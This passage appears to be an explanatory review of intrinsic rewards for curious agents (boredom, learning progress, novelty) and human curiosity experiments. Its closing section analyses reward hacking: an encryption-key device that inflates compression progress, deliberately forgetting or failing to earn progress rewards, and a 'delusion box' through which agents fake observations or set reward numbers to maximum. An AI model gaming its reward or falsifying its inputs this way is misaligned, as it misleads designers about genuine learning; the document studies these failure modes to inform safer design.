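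A reward that merely fades with repetition does not solve the problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small world with four possible observations and a novelty bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier sightings of an observation. The agent can either make an inspection, after which it sees almost only one observation, or keep a random display running. The display spreads sightings over several observations, so each stays rarer and gives a higher bonus. If all four appear equally often, the bonus after 100 steps is about 0.20 per step with the display, compared with 0.10 for a single repeated observation. Both bonuses keep shrinking, but the display's stays about twice as large.

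Boredom must also be specific to an activity. Caron and colleagues describe a common design in which the weight on all exploration rewards declines over time, which makes the agent less interested in everything, including places it has never visited. They argue that the reward itself should fade wherever the agent has learned how its surroundings behave. Information gain and the reward of Hou and colleagues both fade in this way, so neither needs a separate boredom term.

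### Devaluing known outcomes

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, gave boredom a model of its own. Their agent has a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and a meta-model, which predicts it from the state alone. The meta-model thus learns what usually happens in that state, given the agent's habits. The gap between the two is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that defines information gain:

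gap = KL(forward model's prediction ‖ meta-model's prediction)

reward = gap before training the meta-model − gap after training it

Suppose the agent steps left or right with equal probability and knows where each step leads. If the meta-model gives the right-hand outcome a probability of only 0.1, the gap for a step to the right is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. Once the meta-model has learned the true probabilities, the gap is one bit for either step and stops shrinking. Yu and colleagues call this devaluation. The outcome has become familiar, and the agent can get more reward only by acting differently or going elsewhere.

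They tested the agent in a simulated landscape with one region that pulled it in and several that pushed it away. Each agent collected experience for 30,000 steps, then trained its forward model on that experience for another 30,000. These are the average errors over 128 runs:

| How the agent chose actions | Final prediction error (%) |
|---|---|
| Devaluation reward | 1.242 |
| Learning progress | 1.288 |
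| Rewards unrelated to its own actions | 1.298 |
| Random movement | 22.145 |

The devaluation reward's advantage over learning progress is statistically significant but small, less than 4% of the error. The comparison also used the one-step version of learning progress, which did worse than random movement in Bhaskara and Wang's grid.

The third row further weakens the case for boredom. At each step, that agent received a reward drawn from those the boredom agents had collected at the same point in training. The reward therefore did not depend on whether the agent's own action had been useful, yet the agent did almost as well as the boredom agents. Most of the improvement over random movement cannot have come from rewarding the right actions. The simulator also contained no randomness, so the experiment does not show whether devaluation protects an agent from a noisy TV. In principle it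 could, because if static does not depend on the action, the two models should come to make the same prediction, leaving no gap to shrink.

### Refusing what the robot already knows

Hangl, Dunjko and colleagues (2017), in *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity*, built a two-armed robot that could refuse to practise a task in a situation it had already mastered. One task was to pick up a book. The robot felt which way the book was facing, chose a preparatory action such as turning it by 90 degrees, and then used a grasp that worked in only one orientation. For each orientation,

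chance of boredom = 1 − β × H

where H measures how evenly the robot spreads its choices among the preparatory actions, from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all equally likely). The team set β to 0.8. With five equally likely actions, the chance of boredom is 20%. If the robot chooses one action 96% of the time and the other four 1% each, H is about 0.14 and the chance rises to 89%.

A bored robot then looked for a more interesting orientation, one with a high H that it could reliably produce in a few moves. In simulations based on the book task, boredom reduced the number of attempts needed for a 90% success rate from 57 to 52 with five preparatory actions, and from 217 to 199 with 20. The long-run reduction was about 9%.

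This kind of boredom gives no protection against impossible goals. Suppose every action fails in some orientation. Each action starts with a weight of 200 and loses 30 per failure, down to a minimum of one. After seven failures each, all five actions have the same weight, so the entropy H is at its maximum and boredom is at its minimum. Hangl and colleagues acknowledge that high entropy can mean there is nothing to learn. The robot would stay with the impossible orientation, and would be drawn back to it whenever it got bored elsewhere and could easily turn the book that way.

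### Shrinking a familiar route

Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, built boredom into an agent's internal map. A neural network φ assigns each state a point on a plane and learns to place states close together if the agent can move between them quickly. A high-level policy chooses directions on this map, and lower-level skills carry them out. After a series of skills, the high-level policy receives

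reward = distance between φ(first state) and φ(last state)

The agent therefore prefers journeys that are long on its own map. The boredom term is the length of the routes that its skills have taken:

boredom term = average over routes of Σ ‖φ(sₖ) − φ(sₖ₊₁)‖

where sₖ is the state after k steps. Training the map to reduce this term, along with the usual mapping loss, shrinks familiar routes. If one corridor has a length of ten on the map and another has a length of eight, the agent will prefer the first until repeated use has shrunk it below eight.

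When Erraqabi and colleagues removed the boredom term, the agent got stuck in all three of their grid mazes. It explored only one of two corridors in a T-shaped maze, stopped at the end of the first corridor in a U-shaped maze, and didn't get past the second room in a four-room maze. With the term, it explored all three mazes fully.

The penalty does more than discourage repetition, however. Maps trained without it were still wrong about which places were far apart, even when the team collected experience evenly from the whole maze so that the agent didn't need to explore. Some of the agent's failure to explore may therefore have come from a poor map. The penalty also depends on how often the agent uses a route, not on whether it is still learning there, so it could drive the agent away from a place where it still has more to learn.

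### How long to wait

If a boredom signal is tied to low progress, the designer must decide how long the agent should keep trying before it gives up. An agent that stops too soon abandons hard tasks it could learn, and one that stops too late wastes time on impossible ones. Stagnation length suggests that the odds of progress fall as a stall continues, but it does not specify how many attempts to allow.

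Suppose half of an agent's tasks are impossible. On the other half, each attempt has a 2% chance of a first success, after which the agent can start to learn. The agent leaves a task after a fixed number of failures and never returns.

| Limit (attempts) | Learnable tasks discovered (%) | Attempts wasted per impossible task | Total attempts per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 20 | 110 |
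| 100 | 87 | 100 | 165 |
| 200 | 98 | 200 | 254 |

An agent with an endless supply of tasks should use the short limit, because each discovery then takes less effort. If only a few tasks matter, the agent should use a longer limit, since with the short one it misses two thirds of the tasks it could learn.

The short limit works in this example because failed attempts do not bring success any closer. Many skills need practice before they show any progress. If a skill always takes 60 attempts to show its first improvement, an agent that quits after 20 will never learn it unless the agent returns to it and has kept what it learned from the earlier attempts.

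An agent can avoid choosing a single limit by allowing 20 attempts on its first visit to a task, 40 on its second, 80 on its third, and so on. Even if it forgets everything between visits, it will learn a skill in less than three times the attempts it would have needed in one sitting. A skill that needs 60 attempts in one sitting would take 120 in all. Impossible tasks would still use up time, but the agent could space its visits to them further and further apart.

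Agrawal and colleagues give a rule for when to return. In one of their simulations, the value of revisiting a place is

value of information = U × (1 − e^(−kN))

where N is the number of trials since the last visit, U is the maximum value and k is the rate at which the place is likely to change. The value drops to zero after a visit and then recovers. In a maze whose rewards moved every five trials, this led the agent to check both ends regularly. If nothing in the world changes, there is less reason to return, but the agent's own skills may have improved enough to make an old task learnable.

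### Restlessness

An agent that leaves each activity too readily keeps switching and finishes nothing. This can happen even if its progress measure is accurate, because learning is often fastest at the start of an activity.

Suppose an agent has an endless bag of coins with unknown biases and is rewarded for progress in the same way as the coin learner described earlier. The first flip of a new coin earns 0.415 bits, and a second flip of the same coin earns an average of 0.31. The agent will do best by flipping each coin once and throwing it away, without learning much about any of them. Because every flip earns a reward for progress and the agent never stays with one activity for long, a detector that looks only for stalled activities would miss the problem.

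Seiler and Dan predict a similar pattern in people, with those who are easily bored but not very curious acquiring broad, shallow knowledge, and those who are curious but seldom bored learning a great deal about a few subjects. They cite a study of people browsing an online encyclopedia, in which some jumped between unrelated articles and others followed closely connected ones. They attribute the first style to boredom and the second to curiosity, but present the resulting differences in knowledge as a hypothesis for future work.

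Poor measurements also cause restlessness. Oudeyer and colleagues described a robot that counted a change of activity as progress, and so would have learned to keep switching. Hangl and colleagues foresaw another loop, in which the robot gets bored, prepares a new situation, gets bored again and never practises. They prevented it by turning boredom off after the robot prepared a new situation, so that it had to make an attempt before it could get bored again.

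A delay when switching has a similar effect. If taking a new coin from the bag took as long as three flips, the agent would make the most progress per unit of time by flipping each coin five times. Five flips are still too few to learn a coin's bias accurately, so a designer who wants the agent to finish learning a skill has to reward completion or require the agent to stay longer.

An agent with a minimum stay also spends that time on each noisy TV, which adds up in a world full of them. It can lose less time by learning which kinds of activity tend to be worthwhile. In an example from Schmidhuber (2010), red boxes contain something to learn and blue boxes contain white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. After a few blue boxes, it can skip the rest without first getting bored with each one.

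## Do people and children follow learning progress?

People also choose what to learn without being rewarded for each choice. If they choose by learning progress, that would be some evidence that the signal works outside simulations. To test this, psychologists have let people move freely between several activities and recorded how much time they spent on each. One study included an activity that nobody could learn.

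### An activity that nobody could learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) recruited 400 people online and analysed the choices of 382. Each person repeatedly picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on both features. In the last family, the computer picked the food at random every time, so neither looking for a rule nor memorizing past answers could help.

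Everyone played each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to play whatever they liked. Everyone received one dollar regardless of performance.

| Family | Share of choices, told to learn (%) | Share of choices, free (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
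| Two features, one relevant | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

People told to learn chose the random family, in which there was nothing to learn, about 92 times out of 250. The free group chose it about 59 times, which is not significantly different from an even split, so neither group avoided it.

Some of this time took little away from their learning, because everyone had to make 250 choices and a person who had mastered the other three families had nothing left to learn. The instruction to learn about all four families may also have led people to think that all four were learnable. The instruction did help overall: 88 of the 196 people told to learn mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 in the free group. Among those who fell short, people told to learn had typically chosen activities that were too hard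 for them, while people in the free group had chosen ones that were too easy.

### Fitting a model to the choices

Ten and colleagues then fitted a model to each of the 365 people who had mastered at least one family. In this model, each family has a value at each moment:

value = w₁ × competence + w₂ × progress

Competence is the success rate over the person's last 15 guesses in that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the success rate over the first 10 of those guesses and the rate over the last 9. The model is more likely to choose a family with a higher value.

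The researchers compared this model with versions that used competence alone, progress alone or neither, using a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Random choice scores 693. The model with both terms averaged 492, which corresponds to giving the family a person chose a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 under random choice. It was the best model for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the free group.

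Recent changes in success rate therefore help predict what people will choose, but people were not necessarily drawn to progress, because the weight on progress could be negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged only 0.06 among people told to learn and 0.08 in the free group, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.64. These figures imply that at least a sixth of each group had negative weights and so tended to move away from activities in which their success rate was changing.

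Like absolute progress, described earlier, this measure counts chance changes in success as learning. For someone guessing at random, the two success rates differ by about 0.14 on average, however long the person plays. A real improvement from 50% to 100% over 60 guesses would add a difference of only about 0.05. A person who followed this measure closely could therefore prefer the random family to one they were slowly mastering.

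Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, reached a similar view by reanalysing data from 159 people in the free group. They reasoned that a good measure of progress should stay low on the random family, but the original measure did not. They then fitted 16 combinations of signals to each person. The combination that fit best for the most people included competence and two kinds of progress: change in the success rate and change in the variance of right and wrong answers. None of the progress measures they examined behaved as it should on every family.

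The best evidence that following progress protects people comes from the original experiment, where Ten and colleagues compared people whose choices depended mainly on progress with people who mainly sought low success rates. The progress-driven people had a weaker preference for the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others. However, part of the difference is built into the grouping, because the random family nearly always has the lowest success rate, so anyone who chose it often was likely to end up in the group that sought low success rates. Across all participants, people who gave progress more weight spent more time on the hardest learnable family, but they did not spend less time on the random one.

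### Leaving one activity and choosing the next

A person who changes activities decides when to stop and what to do instead. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, separated these two decisions with a game of hide-and-seek. Fifty-five adults played with three cartoon characters that hid behind a long hedge. The player guessed where a character would reappear, saw where it did, and could switch characters at any time. Good guesses earned no reward. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a spot that rarely moved. Another's were close to a spot that moved often, and the third was intermediate in both respects.

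The researchers used a model of each player's learning to estimate

progress = error on the previous guess − error on the latest guess

An increase of one standard deviation in progress lowered players' odds of switching characters by about 12%. A character's novelty, which fell each time the player chose it, had no significant effect on leaving (p = 0.09). When players did switch, novelty affected their choice of the next character much more than expected progress did, with odds ratios of 2.39 and 1.27, where 1 would mean no effect. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Players did not get better at predicting the widely scattered character, and it was the one they liked least.

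Progress over a single guess is hard to distinguish from success on that guess. If a player's error falls from five centimetres to one, progress is high, but the latest guess was also good. Someone who stays after good guesses and leaves after bad ones would therefore appear to follow progress. The analysis of the adults' decisions to leave did not include the size of the latest error as a competing explanation.

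A later version for children did include it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) recruited 102 children and analysed data from 87, who played for about four minutes on average. The size of the error did not predict when the children left a character. Those who were getting better at guessing tended to leave when progress was low, while those who were not tended to leave when progress was high and preferred to stay with familiar characters. (One sentence in the paper's results gives the opposite direction for progress in the second group, but the fitted coefficient and the paper's discussion both match the direction given here.) When choosing the next character, the children favoured both novelty (odds ratio 1.34) and expected progress (odds ratio 1.42).

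As a group, the children did not improve during the game, so many of them had little progress to follow. Poli and colleagues also point out that children may learn more because they leave unproductive activities, or they may leave those activities because they have understood the game.

An earlier experiment, which Poli and colleagues describe in the adult study, found no effect of progress. Adults chose freely among 64 games and reported how much they were improving, but their reports did not predict their choices. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they had not played. The later studies calculated progress from performance instead, so this result may only show that people are poor judges of their own progress.

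### Progress before the first success

When a person tries every combination on a lock, their success rate and competence progress stay at zero until they find the right one, even though each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) call this hidden advance "latent learning progress" in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*.

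They tested the idea on 175 university students with a computer game about alchemy, which researchers have since given to language models too. On each of 144 trials, a student chose one of six potions and then picked two or four ingredients in order. If the recipe was right, a flask filled up. There were four ingredients to choose from and no repeats, which allows 12 recipes with two ingredients and 24 with four. Until the student found the right one, Molinaro and colleagues calculated

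latent measure = 1 − recipes tried / recipes possible

After a success, the measure dropped to zero. Despite its name, it tracks the remaining distance to the goal, so it falls as the student gets closer.

A model that combined this measure with the success rate best described an estimated 63% of the students. A version that added a preference about potions with related recipes best described another 22%, and a model with the success rate and ordinary learning progress best described only 12%. The first model also ranked highest in six variations of the analysis, including one that allowed for a habit of repeating the previous choice. Both of its weights were negative on average, meaning that students favoured potions they could not yet make and for which few recipes remained.

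Every potion in the experiment could be made, so it does not show how students would treat an impossible one. Taken literally, the winning model would keep choosing it. Once a student had tried all 12 recipes for an impossible potion, its success rate and latent measure would both be zero. Both weights are negative, so zero is the highest value a potion can have. With average weights, the model would pick the impossible potion roughly ten times as often as one the student had hardly tried. A student would presumably notice that there were no recipes left, but the model does not include that knowledge.

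### Fifty images with nothing to find

People are drawn to novelty even when it teaches them little. The 2008 brain-imaging study *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that a model predicted people's choices best when it gave unfamiliar options a higher starting value. This added value was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards.

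In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built something close to a noisy TV for people. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three buttons under each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the route to them ran through six others. At the fourth image on this route, one button led to a random member of a set of 50 images, none of which contained a reward. From each of those, two buttons led to another random member of the set, and the third led back to the route.

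Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, but the route led each participant to the same one almost every time, and the value of that goal differed between participants. Those who had found the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to keep looking, while those who had found the 4-franc goal knew there was nothing better.

The study analysed 57 people. The 21 whose goal was worth 2 francs searched longest, and their searches showed no sign of getting shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some participants with the 4-franc goal also kept going back to the random images. Most participants had a good idea of how to reach the goal, and 30 of the 57 could draw the entire route afterwards.

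Searching made economic sense for the 2-franc group, since a better goal might have been hidden among the random images. The 4-franc group's searching is better evidence of fixation, and the study may understate the amount. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people who had taken more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round, which they considered a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group.

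To identify what drew people to the random images, the team fitted models that sought novelty, surprise or information gain, as well as one with no intrinsic reward. Novelty fitted best in all three groups, and information gain came second. The supplementary materials to the study define the novelty reward as

novelty = −log(how often the image has appeared, as a share of all images seen)

This novelty depends on each image's share of what a person sees, so it need not fade with experience, unlike the 1/√n bonus. Suppose a person spends half their time among the 50 random images and half among the eight others that are not goals. Each random image makes up 1% of what they see, and each of the others about 6%. The random images are therefore more novel, and remain so after ten thousand clicks if the proportions hold.

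The winning model has 27 fitted parameters. It predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with a third for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data and do not claim that it reproduces what happens in people's minds. They treat progress in prediction as a kind of information gain and did not test competence progress.

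What people seek may also depend on their goal. *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 study, found that novelty explained exploration better than surprise did in a similar task without the random images. Its discussion suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if their task were to draw an accurate map. The monster experiment supports the idea that goals matter, since a single instruction to learn raised the time people spent on the random family by more than half.

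### What a good fit leaves open

Model fitting shows which of several candidate signals best predicts choices. It cannot rule out a signal that nobody included, and it does not easily separate signals that change together. Learning progress is closely tied to novelty, difficulty and success because an activity is usually new and hard when a person starts it, then becomes familiar and easy as they improve with practice.

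A model with a progress term may fit someone's choices well even if they never estimate their progress. For example, someone who works through activities from the easiest to the hardest, moving on after ten correct answers in a row, will spend most of their time where their success rate is changing. Choices also cause progress, because people improve at what they practise. Ten and colleagues found that progress still helped to predict choices when they added a term for familiarity. They left that term out of their main models because familiarity in their task depends only on past choices, so using it to explain choices would be circular.

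An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling the feedback. Two groups could play the same unlearnable game and see the same average score, but one group's score would rise over time while the other's stayed flat. If the first group played longer, apparent progress would be the likely reason. That result would also show that a false signal of progress can keep people playing a game they can't learn. None of the experiments above manipulated progress in this way.

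### From people to artificial agents

Different experiments may favour different signals because the best way to explore depends on the environment. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward in a wide range of artificial environments. They scored the agents on how many places they discovered, how accurate their world models became and how evenly they spread their visits. Agents that sought information gain usually did best on discovery and model accuracy, while those that sought novelty usually spread their visits most evenly. An agent that sought both came close to the best result on all three scores.

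This makes people's mixture of motives look less like a flaw. It does not settle whether an artificial agent should copy that mixture, because the simulated agents kept exact counts in small worlds and none of the six rewards was learning progress itself.

The hide-and-seek results suggest a design in which an agent leaves an activity when progress is low and chooses the next by novelty and expected progress together. But if such an agent treated every random image as a separate activity, it could go from one to the next indefinitely. To avoid this, it would have to recognise all the images as a single activity, much as GRIMGEP grouped images before measuring progress on them.

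Human experiments also provide little evidence about long runs. The monster game had four activities and lasted about an hour. A person who spends a third of an hour on something unlearnable loses 20 minutes, but an agent that spent a third of a month this way would lose ten days. Telling people to learn as much as possible about everything on offer made them spend more time on something unlearnable, and a designer might naturally give an open-ended agent the same instruction.

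Latent progress may be easier to use in software than in people, because a program can keep a perfect record of what it has tried. When the possibilities are few and the results reliable, the program can also use that record to tell when a goal is impossible. The agent would need to mark such a goal as impossible, since the formula fitted to the students gives zero both for a solved recipe and for an unsolved one with no options left.

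## Can an agent earn progress rewards without learning anything useful?

An artificial agent rewarded for learning progress can earn more by faking it, whereas a person who follows learning progress gains nothing by doing so. In the coin-flip tasks described earlier, the agent only appears to make progress. Most of the cases in this section are harder to rule out, because the agent really does improve by the measure its designers chose.

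### A million zeros and a key

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the best goal to give an AI and expected that goal to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher, objected. He argued that such an AI would achieve larger compression gains by building devices that encrypt regular data with a secret key and later reveal the key.

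Suppose a device picks a 256-bit key at random and uses it to encrypt a million zeros. The agent sees what looks like a million coin flips and needs about a million bits to store them. Once the device displays the key, the agent can describe the stream as a million zeros encrypted with that key, which takes about 300 bits if its compressor already contains the encryption method. The compression progress is about 999,700 bits, compared with 930 for the repeated 50-bit pattern in the earlier example. The agent can collect the same reward again by restarting the device with a new key. The device has to choose the key, because a key chosen by the agent would already be in its stored history, and the compressor could use it immediately.

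The same trick earns far less reward under information gain. The key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an agent that knows how the device works can gain at most 256 bits by learning the key, however long the stream is.

| Reward | When the stream arrives | When the key arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Compression progress, limited computing power | 0 | about 999,700 bits |
| Compression progress, unlimited computing power | 0 | 0 |
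| Information gain, limited computing power | 0 | 256 bits |
| Information gain, unlimited computing power | 256 bits | 0 |

The trick needs a compressor that can run the cipher but not break it, such as one that writes and executes programs. With unlimited computing power, the agent could try every key until one turned the stream into zeros, so seeing the key would add nothing, but no real computer can try 2²⁵⁶ keys. A typical neural-network world model would probably not learn a modern cipher even with the key in view, so the stream would still look random to it and the agent would earn no progress reward.

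Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that supports the claim that a limited compressor cannot shorten the stream in advance. They split the shortest description that a time-limited observer can use into a random part and a structural part. The structural part, which they call epiplexity, is the length of the model. For a secure generator that stretches a k-bit seed into n bits, they prove that the random part is close to n bits and the structural part is close to a small constant, although the output contains only k bits of information in the classical sense. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist and describes what happens as seeds grow, so it gives no exact figure for a 256-bit key.

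A designer could use the same split to reward growth in the model instead of bits saved. When the key appears, the random part shrinks by almost a million bits, while the model grows by a few hundred, so the device would earn a few hundred bits per key. Finzi and colleagues propose their measure for choosing training data, not as a reward. An agent that failed to find the shortest description might also be rewarded too much for a model that is larger than necessary.

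### Can the compression reward be repaired?

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) describes an objection similar to Yudkowsky's and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. In Rayhawk's version, a generator turns an n-bit seed into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent then looks up the seed. Looks shows that the gain in compression disappears if the compressor has unlimited time, because a short program can search for the seed. If the description length also includes the logarithm of the running time, the gain is only about log n bits.

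That second result depends on the enormous length of Rayhawk's sequence, which takes almost as long to write out as the seed takes to find. In Yudkowsky's version, decoding a million bits is far quicker than searching 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the same accounting would allow a gain of roughly 250 bits, which is still tiny compared with a million. But as Looks points out, compression progress is meant for agents that lack the computing power for such searches, and the trick works on those agents.

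Looks therefore suggests weighting the data in advance, so that an agent earns no reward for compressing a random-looking sequence but some for compressing books or pictures of faces. An agent could get around this by encrypting a book. The designer would then have to decide whether to base the weight on the scrambled text or on the book's content, and in the second case the device produces rewards again.

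Another repair is to subtract reward for new data. Schmidhuber's formula compares two compressors on the same history, so the agent loses nothing when a million random-looking bits arrive. If it instead lost one point for every bit added to its total description, it would lose a million points to the stream and regain slightly fewer from the key. The device would no longer produce a net gain, but nothing else would either, because the agent's lifetime reward would be minus the final length of its compressed history. The agent would therefore do best in a dark room, where its observations would add very little to that length.

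Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing the problem, but there is no known published reply from Schmidhuber. *Driven by Compression Progress* contains the start of a reply, since the agent is supposed to find or create previously unknown regularities. After the first device, the cipher is familiar and only the key is new. However, the formula counts bits saved, not new kinds of regularity. The paper also explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

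Judging activities by how long they have stagnated makes the problem worse, because the device has always produced a breakthrough recently. This is still a thought experiment, and there is no report of a trained agent discovering the trick.

### Forgetting in order to relearn

A reward for competence progress creates a simpler temptation. Suppose an agent's success rate on a goal swings between 0.4 and 0.8.

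| What the reward counts | Rise to 0.8 | Fall to 0.4 | Full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains minus losses | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Size of the change, in either direction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An agent that learns a skill perfectly from nothing and keeps it earns 1 in total under all three rules. An agent that forgets and relearns part of the skill a hundred times earns 40 from those cycles if the reward ignores losses and 80 if it counts them as progress. It can also earn these rewards without forgetting, by repeatedly failing on purpose for a while and then succeeding again.

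When losses count against gains, cycling cannot pay, because the intermediate values cancel. If c₀, c₁, …, c_T are the successive success rates, then

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c_T − c_{T−1}) = c_T − c₀

The total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, and it can never exceed 1.

Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, which spoils the exact cancellation. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the total over an unlimited future becomes

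discounted total = weighted average of future success rates − present success rate

where the success rate after t steps has weight (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). Forgetting still does not pay, because it lowers the average. With γ at 0.99, an agent that drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and recovers 100 steps later loses 0.4 at once and regains an amount worth only 0.15, for a net loss of 0.25. What discounting adds is a preference for learning early.

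A designer can restore the cancellation by setting the reward at each step to γ × new success rate − old success rate. The discounted total is then −c₀, where c₀ is the initial success rate, whatever the agent does. Such a reward can guide learning, but it gives an ideal agent no reason to prefer learning to idling.

Gains and losses also fail to cancel when some losses are never subtracted from the reward. γ-Progress, which compares a world model with a slowly updated copy of itself, can be negative, but it scores both models only on what the agent is currently observing. Suppose the agent stays away from a corridor for so long that its network forgets what was there, and the copy eventually forgets too. When the agent returns, both models make large errors, and the agent earns reward as the network relearns faster than the copy. The earlier forgetting didn't reduce its reward because the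 agent was observing other things at the time. Training on stored experience reduces such forgetting, and Schmidhuber's proposal to score each compressor on the entire history would detect a loss wherever it occurred.

Another solution is to reward the agent only when it beats its best previous score on a goal. An agent that had reached 0.8 would earn nothing more until it exceeded 0.8, so relearning would earn no reward, and the total reward for each goal could not exceed 1. A lucky run could set a record above the agent's true ability, though that would only use up the limited reward sooner. However, the agent would have no incentive to restore a skill it had lost by accident, so something else would have to schedule that practice.

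Accidental forgetting is common. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) points out that methods that reward prediction error assume the reward for a given place only falls, and that forgetting breaks this assumption by making places the agent has already visited rewarding again. Colas and colleagues describe a run in which their robot arm lost a skill without their interference. The change in its success rate raised the skill's measured progress, so the agent practised it more. The Minecraft agent also forgot and relearned skills in cycles. In both systems, though, progress only determined what the agent practised, so the policy was not rewarded for forgetting. The formulas suggest that an agent could forget deliberately for reward, but researchers have not yet reported this in a trained agent.

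### An endless supply of easy lessons

An agent can earn progress rewards without any trick if its surroundings offer unlimited things that are easy to learn but useless to know. One example is a directory that pairs made-up names with random ten-digit numbers. An agent that memorises an entry predicts it better next time, so its prediction progress is real, and it gains about 33 bits of information. But compression progress gives no reward for an entry seen only once, just as it gave none for the memorised coin flips.

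In this case, information gain also depends on how the agent models the numbers. If it treats each number as a fact about the world, learning it counts as knowledge, but if it treats the numbers as draws from a random source, they are noise and reading them soon stops earning reward. The same is true of the encryption keys. The designer determines which way the agent treats them by choosing which explanations of the world it considers, usually without considering cases like directories.

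Slight variations on a familiar task are more troublesome, because they share real structure. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Learning progress gives some protection, since a variation that the agent masters on the first attempt shows no improvement. But variations that need a little practice do show improvement, and the agent may never run out of them.

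Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They removed the need to survive and kept 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as gathering materials and making tools. They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones with a number attached, such as collecting four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks to represent things far beyond the agent's abilities, and always counted these as failures.

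If the 105 learnable tasks all showed equal progress, an agent choosing by progress would avoid the impossible tasks but still spend only 14% of its practice on the interesting ones, compared with 1.3% for an agent choosing at random. A method that also filtered out boring tasks did better than learning progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated environments. Trivial learning is therefore the best-supported concern discussed here, although the researchers added the distractions themselves, and the distractions affected the scheduler, not the policy.

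### Taking control of the senses

All these agents receive observations they cannot alter. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could alter them. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which applies the program to the observation the world returns. They considered four ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

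| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward number in its observations | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Fakes them if that is quicker |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

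The reinforcement learner will use the box even without being certain that it exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the learner expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds.

The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because the box returns only what the agent programmed, which cannot help the agent tell one possible outside world from another. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau said more generally that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce.

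Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not present them as theorems. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs and that knowledge-seekers value very specialised things, which limits their use as a model for other agents. The argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows how its environment works, though Ring and Orseau expect the same behaviour from a version that has to learn this.

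How easily an agent can earn progress rewards without learning anything useful depends partly on what it can change. If a separate module computes progress and passes the result to the agent as a number, an agent that can overwrite the number is in the same position as the reinforcement learner, whatever the number was supposed to measure. If the agent can change only its observations, Orseau's argument gives some reassurance, but it assumes an agent that can foresee everything its own program will produce. Real agents can't, so they could program the box to act as Yudkowsky's encryption device, or to show one easy pattern after another. In many systems, the policy and the world model are also separate networks, so the world model would have to learn a pattern from scratch even though the policy had chosen it.

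Interference can also be less drastic. Progress is the difference between two measurements, so an agent can raise it by making the earlier measurement worse or the later test easier. The early robot design had this weakness by accident, since it would have mistaken turning from an object to a wall for progress. The delusion box is a thought experiment about ideal agents, and no one has tested it on an agent trained with a progress reward.

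### What the theorems about knowledge-seekers cover

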